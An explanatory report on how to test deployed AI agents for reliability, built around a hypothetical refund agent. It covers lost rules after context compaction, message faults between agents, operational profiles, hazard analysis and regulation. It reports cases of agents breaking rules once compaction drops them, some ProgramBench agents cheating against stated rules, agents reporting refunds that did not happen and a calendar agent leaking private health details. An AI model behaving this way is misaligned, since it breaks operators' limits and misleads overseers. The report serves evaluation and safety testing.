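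Yue tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox before giving it the real one, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. A small inbox probably never filled the context window, so her test could not have revealed the problem.

### Does losing the rule change what the agent does?

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. The agent reviewed an inbox under Yue's rule until the history passed 100,000 tokens and the scaffold compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

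Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the violations only to 13 in 100. This may be because the summary can also change the task, as in one printed example where it changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The before and after figures come from different stages of the same sessions, so they don't show what the agent would have done if someone had told it to continue with its full history.

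*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Each of nine tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some harmless work, the agent receives a request that would break the rule, and a program checks its tool call. Seven models received the same requests. They never broke the rule when it was still in the full history, but they broke it in 30% of runs after the history was compacted and in 47% when they had never been given the rule.

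Three language models judged whether the rule was still present in 81 of the compacted histories. By majority vote, it was present in 18, and the agents never broke it in those runs. They broke it in 40% of the other 63 runs, so an agent that has lost a rule behaves much like one that never had it.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for general norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they can follow them without a reminder. Violations of one organisation-specific rule, a $100 spending limit similar to the shop's £100 limit, rose by 43 points. Refusal benchmarks mostly test general norms, so a good refusal score is little evidence that an agent will keep to the shop's limit.

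The 30% figure depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen kept very short. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and 7% of runs broke them. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and 28% of runs broke them. The rule's position also matters. In a smaller test, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry.

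### How often do rules disappear?

Wang and colleagues also built ConPACT, a test suite that inserts one of 15 rules into a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacts the history and checks whether the rule survived. On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini alone ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Two of the three types of history are separate conversations joined together, and a rule may be easier to lose among unrelated topics.

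Real sessions give a better result. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions of people working with a coding agent and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions on what to build, which made up more than a third of the total, but they lost 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Yue's instruction was of the kind lost more often.

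Salle and colleagues also tested frontier models on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a program. The first message forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from it. On average, summaries omitted about one of these three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the scaffold's instructions explicitly called for lasting constraints to be included. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

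Some of the increase over time may come from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, the two OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. If most of the late summaries are theirs, the average across models would rise even if no model got worse during a run.

The benchmark scores hardly reflected these losses. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, forcing compaction earlier made no measurable difference to performance. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal in such benchmarks never changes and that the agent can reread its own files to check its progress. The agent can't recover a rule this way if the rule exists only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores only the finished work can therefore include dozens of compactions without detecting that such a rule was lost.

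A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. Li and colleagues cite a study by Hadeliya and others, which reported that refusal rates shift by 30–70% once the context exceeds 100,000 tokens. Chen tried to rule out length as the cause of the violations by testing an uncompacted history, and found no violations there. But that history had only 5,900 tokens, too few to show what happens at 100,000. Saving the rule outside the summary won't help if the model overlooks it anyway.

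### A minimal test for lost rules

The shop could test this by having the agent work through a long series of ordinary cases before a customer asks for the £300 refund. Only the history before that request differs between runs.

| History before the request | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full history with the approval rule | Violations without compaction |
| The scaffold's own summary | Violations after compaction |
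| The same summary with the rule added back | Whether the missing rule explains the difference |
| Full history without the rule | What the agent does if nobody tells it to ask |

If adding the rule back removes the violations, the summary's only important fault was omitting it. If many violations remain, as in the inbox experiment, the summary probably distorted the task as well. If 100 runs with the full history produce no violations, six violations in 100 runs after compaction would be enough for a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

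The shop could save money by lowering the threshold so that compaction happens early, but this might make the agent look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 90% of rules survived in one type of history at 10,000 tokens, and survival fell as the history grew. The test should therefore use the real system's length and summary settings. The tester should also keep every summary, since an agent may lose the rule and still happen to ask for approval.

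The usual remedy is to store rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main experiment. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the remedy did not make them needlessly cautious. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules from the user's messages, which preserved 90–95% of the rules. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%, but they measured it with two-choice questions, on which guessing would have scored 50%.

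A stored rule can also become outdated. Salle and colleagues call for tests in which the user's instructions change over time. For example, the shop might raise its limit to £150 in one session and lower it to £50 in a later one. When a customer asks for £120 in a third session, the agent should ask for approval. If it pays without asking, the tester needs to see the saved notes to know whether the scaffold kept the old limit or the agent ignored the new one. A test that starts every task with an empty memory can't detect either fault.

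### How an error spreads between agents

Suppose the shop divides the work between a checker, which looks up orders, and a payer, which issues refunds. The checker writes that the order qualifies for £40 and that the shop has already paid it, but only the first half of the message arrives. The message looks complete, so the payer pays the £40 again and reports a successful refund to a third agent, which tells the customer. In a cascade like this, each agent after the fault does its job correctly with the information it has, so none of them has an obvious reason to stop.

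In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs. Their taxonomy has 29 categories. Twenty are technical sources of faults, such as a lost data packet or a broken connection. Seven describe the message as it reaches the agent, which may be late, missing, incomplete, altered, repeated, out of date or in the wrong format. The other two are effects on the group, namely disrupted work and wrong beliefs or decisions. The same source can produce different symptoms. A fixed network delay led to a late message in 58.3% of runs and to a timeout in the rest.

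The main experiment used 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair, with three models and three ways of organising the agents. In the sequential design, a worker sends its findings through a verifier to the agent that makes the decision. The flat design adds a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor assigns the work and receives the findings. Each run with a fault had a matching fault-free run through the same test software.

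Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the group carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
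| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Findings lost or too late | 0% |

A missing message leaves its recipient waiting, but the recipient can mistake an incomplete one for a normal message. ToolMaze showed the same weakness in single agents. The 20.7% figure covers only about two-thirds of the failures because the rest lacked complete records.

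The scoring also makes incomplete messages look especially harmful. Some tasks count as successful only if the expected evidence reaches the end of the chain. In one Reddit task, the final answer was correct, but the run failed because three required pieces of evidence were missing. In SWE-bench tasks, missing content caused every run of the flat design to fail, though some of those answers may also have been right. This strictness is reasonable for the shop, since a payer that skips its evidence will eventually pay the wrong person. But the figures don't measure how often customers would be harmed.

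### Second routes and second looks

The flat design succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Most of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the direct route carries a copy of the findings from before the fault. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced any findings, the designs differed by less than one percentage point. The result supports sending important evidence by a second route, but it gives little reason to think flat groups are safer in general.

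A later tool result can also stop a cascade. In some of the web administration tasks, the injector removed a tool result while the agents were still gathering information. In 82 of 110 such runs with DeepSeek's model, the agents later received another result, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another result failed.

Zhou and colleagues then compared two kinds of protection on a task with 106 failures. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates repaired 72 of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if necessary repaired the other 34. Neither method repaired any of the failures that the other did. Using both raised the success rate to 100% in all five conditions tested.

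But that 100% holds only while a clean source remains. In the sequential design, both protections together rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery of the evidence, and none when it also affected the repeat deliveries. A tester should therefore repeat the fault during recovery. A tester should also look beyond the final result, because in one comparison an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the flat design's unprotected runs, even though every run succeeded.

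### Repeating a run and finding the cause

Two runs with the same task and the same fault may unfold differently. One agent may ask a question that another skips. Of the 16,200 faults that Zhou and colleagues scheduled, 318 never took effect. When a run fails, the visible mistake may come many messages after its cause.

Distributed tracing helps with the second problem. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds tracing to an existing group of agents. It records each agent's steps, model calls and tool calls under one label for the whole run. For each message, it records the sender, the receiver and a digital fingerprint of the content, so a tester can check whether the text changed on the way. The tool can also delay, drop or shorten messages and make tools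 time out, and it marks each injected fault in the trace. Two related tools also inject faults. According to Zhou and colleagues, AgentChaos alters the replies from a model's interface, and MAS-FIRE injects message faults along with other kinds.

A trace doesn't make runs repeatable, though. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a group of software-writing agents, and the average run took 59 seconds longer. The median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs accounted for most of the average increase. They interpret this as a delay that grows as it passes through the group. But a pause doesn't change what the message says, and ordinary differences between runs could explain much of the extra time. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how large those differences are.

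The order of events in a trace can prevent a wrong diagnosis. In the ProgramBench runs, some agents broke the rules against cheating, and the summaries written during compaction often omitted those rules. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating had begun before the first compaction, so the omissions could not have started it. They suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in a summary.

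A tester usually has to swap one part and keep the rest to find out which part is responsible for a failure. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and measured how often the agent then broke a rule. Each rate comes from only 15 runs.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
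| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed safe when it worked from its own summaries, but broke the rule in about half of the runs with any other summariser's. Chen has good evidence that violations depend on the summariser, but goes too far in concluding that they don't depend on the agent. With the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%. A shop that uses one model for summaries and another for refunds would therefore have to test the two together.

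## How can tests be matched to real deployments, and who has the data?

A shop that tests its refund agent together with its summariser still has to decide which requests to include and in what proportions. The same agent can fail often in one shop and rarely in another because their customers ask for different things. Getting the proportions right requires usage logs and incident records, most of which belong to the companies that run the systems.

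### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate in use

An operational profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that a system meets in use, with their frequencies. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to work one out for ordinary software, so that developers could divide their effort among functions according to use. If pₖ is the share of cases of kind k, and fₖ is the agent's failure rate on them, then

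failure rate in use = Σ pₖ × fₖ.

The table applies this to an agent with invented failure rates on four kinds of case. The benchmark has the same number of each kind. One shop sells kettles and the other sells furniture.

| Kind of case | Agent's failure rate | Share in benchmark | Share in kettle shop | Share in furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item, up to £100 | 0.1% | 25% | 90% | 50% |
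| Two items from one order | 2% | 25% | 7% | 10% |
| Refund above £100 | 4% | 25% | 2% | 35% |
| Order paid partly by gift card | 10% | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| Overall failure rate | – | 4.03% | 0.41% | 2.15% |

The benchmark overstates the failure rate about tenfold for the kettle shop and twofold for the furniture shop. A benchmark made mostly of easy cases would understate it.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies real test scores to a hypothetical user's mix of questions. GPT-4o got 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of the user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is about 84%. If only 20% resemble the first, it is about 62%. The scores come from HIP-LLM, a method for assessing the reliability of language models. The paper that introduced the method, *A Hierarchical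 Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), had no real usage data, so it based its mix partly on the sizes of the benchmark datasets, which don't measure how often users ask each kind of question.

Benchmark designers have good reason to include many hard cases, since easy ones reveal few faults. Zhao calls testing designed to find faults debug testing, and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which is used to judge whether a system is good enough for its expected use. The two can favour very different repairs. Fixing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

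A shop can use the same runs for both purposes if it corrects for how it chose the cases. Suppose refunds above £100 make up half of the test but only 2% of real work. Each failure on such a refund counts as 0.04 of a failure (0.02/0.5), and every other failure counts as 1.96 (0.98/0.5). To estimate the failure rate in use, the shop adds up the weighted failures and divides by the number of runs. This works only if the test cases within each group resemble the real ones.

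### Estimating the profile from a log

The shop can estimate the shares from its own records, but rare cases are a problem. If m of M logged cases are of one kind, *More Agents, More Reliable?* puts the expected share between

m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M),

where s is the weight given to prior belief. With s = 2 and 20 large refunds among 1,000 cases, the range is 2.0% to 2.2%. For a kind of case that never appears in the log, the range is 0% to 0.2%, so the shop can't treat it as impossible. The range covers only the choice of prior. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the 20 large refunds would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

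The paper's own case study, in which agents extract chemical hazard statements from official web pages, assumes that 20% of the substances have one hazard statement and 80% have more, instead of using this formula. It also groups the substances by the correct answer, which nobody would know when sorting a real log. A shop would have to group its cases by something visible in the request, such as the amount or the number of items.

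Cases still vary, even within well-chosen groups. Customers can ask for the same refund in many ways, and an agent may handle one wording better than another. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how often real users choose the bad formats. A shop would also need to know this, and could estimate it by sampling customers' actual messages rather than writing one standard request for each kind of case.

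### What happens when benchmark scores meet real frequencies

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to harmful requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

The refusal rates come from the benchmark AIR 2024, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku, with the published values beside the correct ones.

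| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused per 100,000 queries | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 | 120 |

The last two published values don't follow from the formula because the paper's main table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and also swaps their results. An appendix has the correct figures. The mistake reverses the paper's own example. With the correct figures, the model fails to refuse sexual requests almost ten times as often as violent ones, mainly because users make sexual requests more often.

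The number of people who use a product can affect its total potential harm more than how well it behaves. Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the researchers put its platform's share of users at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude's. These estimates are illustrations based on assumed usage, and they don't mean that one conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol is more dangerous. They could still help a health agency decide which product to examine first.

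Such prevalence data are much less useful for testing agents. WildChat can show how often people ask for something, but the double refund depends on what happens after the request. A tester would also need to know how often confirmations arrive late, whether late ones cluster, which tools the agent may use, and how much money is at stake. Bug reports can't show how often delays happen, because they leave out the calls that worked.

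The order of events matters too. A customer who hears nothing may write again while the first refund is still pending, and a count of refund requests doesn't distinguish this from requests about two separate orders. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a tool that software testers use for this, the usage model. It lists the states a system can be in during use and gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. For the shop, it could include the probability that a customer writes again within an hour of an unanswered request. But the usual form, a Markov chain, assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. An agent that lost a rule three hours ago violates this assumption unless the state includes what is left in its memory.

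### How hazard analysis chooses what to test

Frequencies show how much weight to give a known kind of case, but not which dangerous cases are missing from the list. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for the missing cases. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that STPA describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers that act on processes and receive feedback from them. Harm can follow if a controller takes an unsafe action, even when every part works as designed.

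Applied to the refund agent, the method runs as follows.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The shop could lose money, or a customer could go without a refund. One hazard is that total payments for an order exceed what the shop owes.
2. **Control structure.** The agent controls the payment service through the refund tool, and gets feedback from the confirmation and the ledger. The scaffold is a controller too, because it can retry a call without asking the model. An employee controls large refunds by approving them.
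3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how issuing a refund could be unsafe.
4. **Loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the analyst works out what could lead to it. Each scenario can become a test.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong. The table applies it to the refund tool.

| The refund is | Unsafe action | Possible cause to test |
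|---|---|---|
| Absent | The customer gets nothing but hears that the refund is done | The request never reaches the payment service |
| Incorrect | The agent refunds £400 for a £40 order | The tool that looks up orders returns a wrong total |
| Mistimed | The agent refunds again before the first payment appears | The ledger updates three minutes late |
| Out of sequence | The agent pays £300 and asks for approval afterwards | The summary has dropped the approval rule |
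| Prolonged | Retries continue after the money has gone out | The service withholds the confirmation |
| Stopped early | The agent refunds two of three items and closes the case | A tool fails halfway through |

Starting from the control action covers both underpayment and overpayment, and it includes the scaffold and the employee from the beginning. But the method gives no probabilities, so the shop still needs its profile to judge which scenarios matter most.

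STPA also produces long lists. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Testing each scenario with one task, run five times, would take 1,600 runs and cost about $2,900 at the price per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid. Paying engineers to write and maintain the 320 scenarios would probably cost far more.

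Language models can do some of that work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at exploring problems systematically with the checklist. But using them introduces new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and finds hazards including a model call that nobody logs and a report that is emailed while validation errors remain. A team that generates its scenarios this way would need someone to check them.

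Hazard lists can also reveal gaps in existing benchmarks. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses a language model to label each existing test case by what goes wrong, where in the agent's work it happens, and the scenario. A generated case counts as new if no existing case has the same thing going wrong at the same point in the work, or if the model judges the scenario to be different. The result depends on the model's labels, but this approach takes less work than having experts read every case in every benchmark.

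### A calendar agent that tells colleagues too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, for listing events, updating them and sending emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues reveals why. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool is harmless enough on its own.

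The analysis starts with what the people involved value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, so the losses include a leak of private information and a late update. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from these losses and turn them into rules that software outside the model can enforce. Each email must leave out anything its recipient shouldn't see, and each change to an event must lead directly to one email per attendee.

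The software would check every tool call before carrying it out. It could block a call, require one, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm. It needs labels to recognise private data, so Doshi and colleagues propose an extension to MCP that would require tool servers to label how confidential their data are.

The rules were tested in a formal model with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the others. This exhaustive search is stronger evidence than a set of test runs without a leak. But Alloy checked a description of the framework, not a working agent, and the guarantee fails if a label is wrong. The rule about notifications also counts calls to the email tool rather than emails that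 arrive. If an email goes out but its confirmation is lost, the software would need another rule for whether the agent may send it again.

### Testing the whole application

A formal model leaves out whatever its designers didn't describe, so someone still has to test the finished product. Singapore AISI recommends in its guide that evaluators access the application the way its users do and reproduce its tools, filters, memory and session history. Their test cases should reflect the product's real purpose, so a medical documentation system should be tested on summarizing consultations rather than on multiple-choice questions.

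The guide also lists malformed tool results and unavailable tools among the risks to consider, so a realistic test environment has to include these failures.

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to check whether an agent did what it claims to have done, which would catch a false report of a refund. It suggests two ways to set a pass mark. For some failures, the evaluator tolerates none, and any occurrence leads to a fix and a retest. For the rest, the evaluator compares the system with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job. The comparison with people would be useful to the shop because its employees presumably also pay some refunds twice.

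Fifty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%, by the rule of three, so the shop would need to state how many runs a zero-tolerance rule requires. The guide refers readers to Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox and Pilot for practical cases. In the United States, NIST's ARIA programme includes field testing. Pan and colleagues summarise a separate NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, in which evaluators set objectives, build tests for the context, take measurements and then question the evidence.

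The shop could also build tests from its own traffic by sampling past conversations, removing personal details and running the opening requests through a copy of the system with a test payment service. Replaying whole conversations is harder, because a new version of the agent may ask a question that the customer in the log never answered, and someone then has to write or simulate the reply. The sample also contains only what customers asked of the old system. If the shop starts accepting refund requests by voice, its log of typed messages will be a poor guide to what customers say.

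Self-driving cars show what field data can achieve when someone records the amount of use. Companies that test them in California report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled the expected number for company m in month t as

exp(αₘ + βₘt) × miles driven,

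so a negative β means fewer disengagements per mile over time. Ranking the companies by raw counts would have given a different order from ranking them by the rate per mile.

For Waymo, β was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, which suggests a slight improvement. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.016, which made the improvement indistinguishable from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement. The analysis doesn't show which cars were safest, because a disengagement is not a crash and a cautious company may have more of them. Operators of agents could keep a similar record by counting tasks or tool calls instead of miles.

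### Who holds the records?

When a refund is paid twice, several companies each hold part of the evidence. The payment service has a record of when it sent the confirmation, the scaffold's log shows the retry, and the shop's ledger shows both payments. If the model ran on a misconfigured server, the company that hosts it may be the only one that knows. An outside evaluator can usually access only the application, often through an API, and may have to accept the operator's confidentiality rules.

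Pan and colleagues say a useful log would link each task's exact configuration to the tools the agent used, changes to its memory, permission checks, human interventions, effects outside the system and any recovery. It would also record exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. When exposure is unknown, they use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates.

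Published figures tend to have the opposite gap, showing that agents are widely used but not how often they fail. For example, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and one by the payments company Stripe that each week it merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. The paper adds that even teams that deploy agents don't always fully measure what their agents can reach.

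In early 2026, NIST's AI centre requested information on the security of AI agents, and the risks it listed included harm from models that no attacker had compromised. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) urges NIST to standardise repeated runs and tests under changed conditions, and to set guidance for each type of deployment. Under that guidance, a customer-service agent that handles money would have to meet a higher standard than an internal research assistant.

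The response also recommends incident reporting modelled on aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously in a structured form. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan are among the signatories, and the response promotes their metrics, so NIST should compare these with alternatives. But incident reporting would be useful without these metrics. For example, a shared record of double payments would help even if it showed only which tools and retry rules were involved.

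### Standards and legal duties

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is a working draft from September 2026, with several authors from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. It proposes a standard document for each deployed agent. The document covers one exact configuration, including the model version, scaffold, tools, credentials and the person responsible. It makes a claim that a test can disprove, namely that the agent works reliably within limits on

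- how much it does without a person;
- where it operates;
- which actions it may and may not take;
- which controls contain it.

Under this scheme, the shop's agent would be in the second-highest of five autonomy tiers, because it handles whole cases but must ask an employee about refunds above £100. The claim would be false if the agent's credentials let it skip the approval. If the shop changed the model or added a tool, it might have to retest, and the old claim could become void.

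The evidence can have three levels. At the lowest, the company compiles its own records. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The lowest level mainly provides an inventory, because a company can describe a safeguard without having tested it. The draft also covers platforms on which employees create many agents. One escape from such a platform's limits would void the claims about every agent that relies on those limits.

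Existing rules leave room for such a standard. According to the draft, the model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents, but it addresses severe, Union-wide risks, so a shop's double refunds would fall far below its threshold.

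In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six current benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies that the code lists. On average, 31.2% of a benchmark's relevant questions fell under "lack of performance reliability". But all six benchmarks consist of questions for a bare model, such as the exam questions in MMLU, so they can't test system failures such as a tool timing out. Prandi and colleagues also note that the industry lags in incident reporting, which benchmarks don't address at all.

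The EU AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems. Article 15 covers resilience to errors and faults, Article 72 covers monitoring once a system is on the market, and Article 73 covers reports of serious incidents. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants would. The duty to be resilient does not specify which faults to test or how many runs are enough, so technical standards will largely determine what it requires in practice.

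### Privacy, secrecy and results for one deployment

Logs of real conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes health problems. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to collect as little data as possible and anonymise it early. An operational profile requires only counts of each kind of case, so the shop doesn't have to release any messages. Investigating a failure takes more detail, and privacy rules may block access to it, as they did for Anthropic's engineers. The rarest cases are the hardest to anonymise, because an unusual combination of order, complaint and date may identify one customer. Testing inside the shop's environment avoids sending the data elsewhere, but the shop then controls what the assessor sees.

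Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold results. A company may reasonably keep its prompts and scaffold design secret, but an assessor could publish the number of runs, the faults and the failures without revealing either. Companies also have an interest in hiding a high failure rate, which is a reason for independent assessment. Anonymous incident reports are a compromise that would help engineers learn about common faults but wouldn't help a shop choose between two suppliers.

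The results do hold for only one deployment, and Singapore AISI lists comparison between systems as an open problem. This matters little for the shop's own decision, since it needs to know about its own agent. But it makes testing expensive for everyone else, because each company would have to start again.

Companies can share some of the work. The draft on reliability profiles proposes a separate benchmark under reference conditions, so that companies can compare agents without assuming that the results match their own use. If such a benchmark reported failure rates for each kind of case and each fault, rather than one total, a furniture shop could weight them by how often its customers bring each kind of case and how often its services time out. That would give it a first estimate of its own failure rate before it ran any tests. It could then spend its testing budget on the parts of its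 system that differ from the reference, such as its summariser or its payment service.
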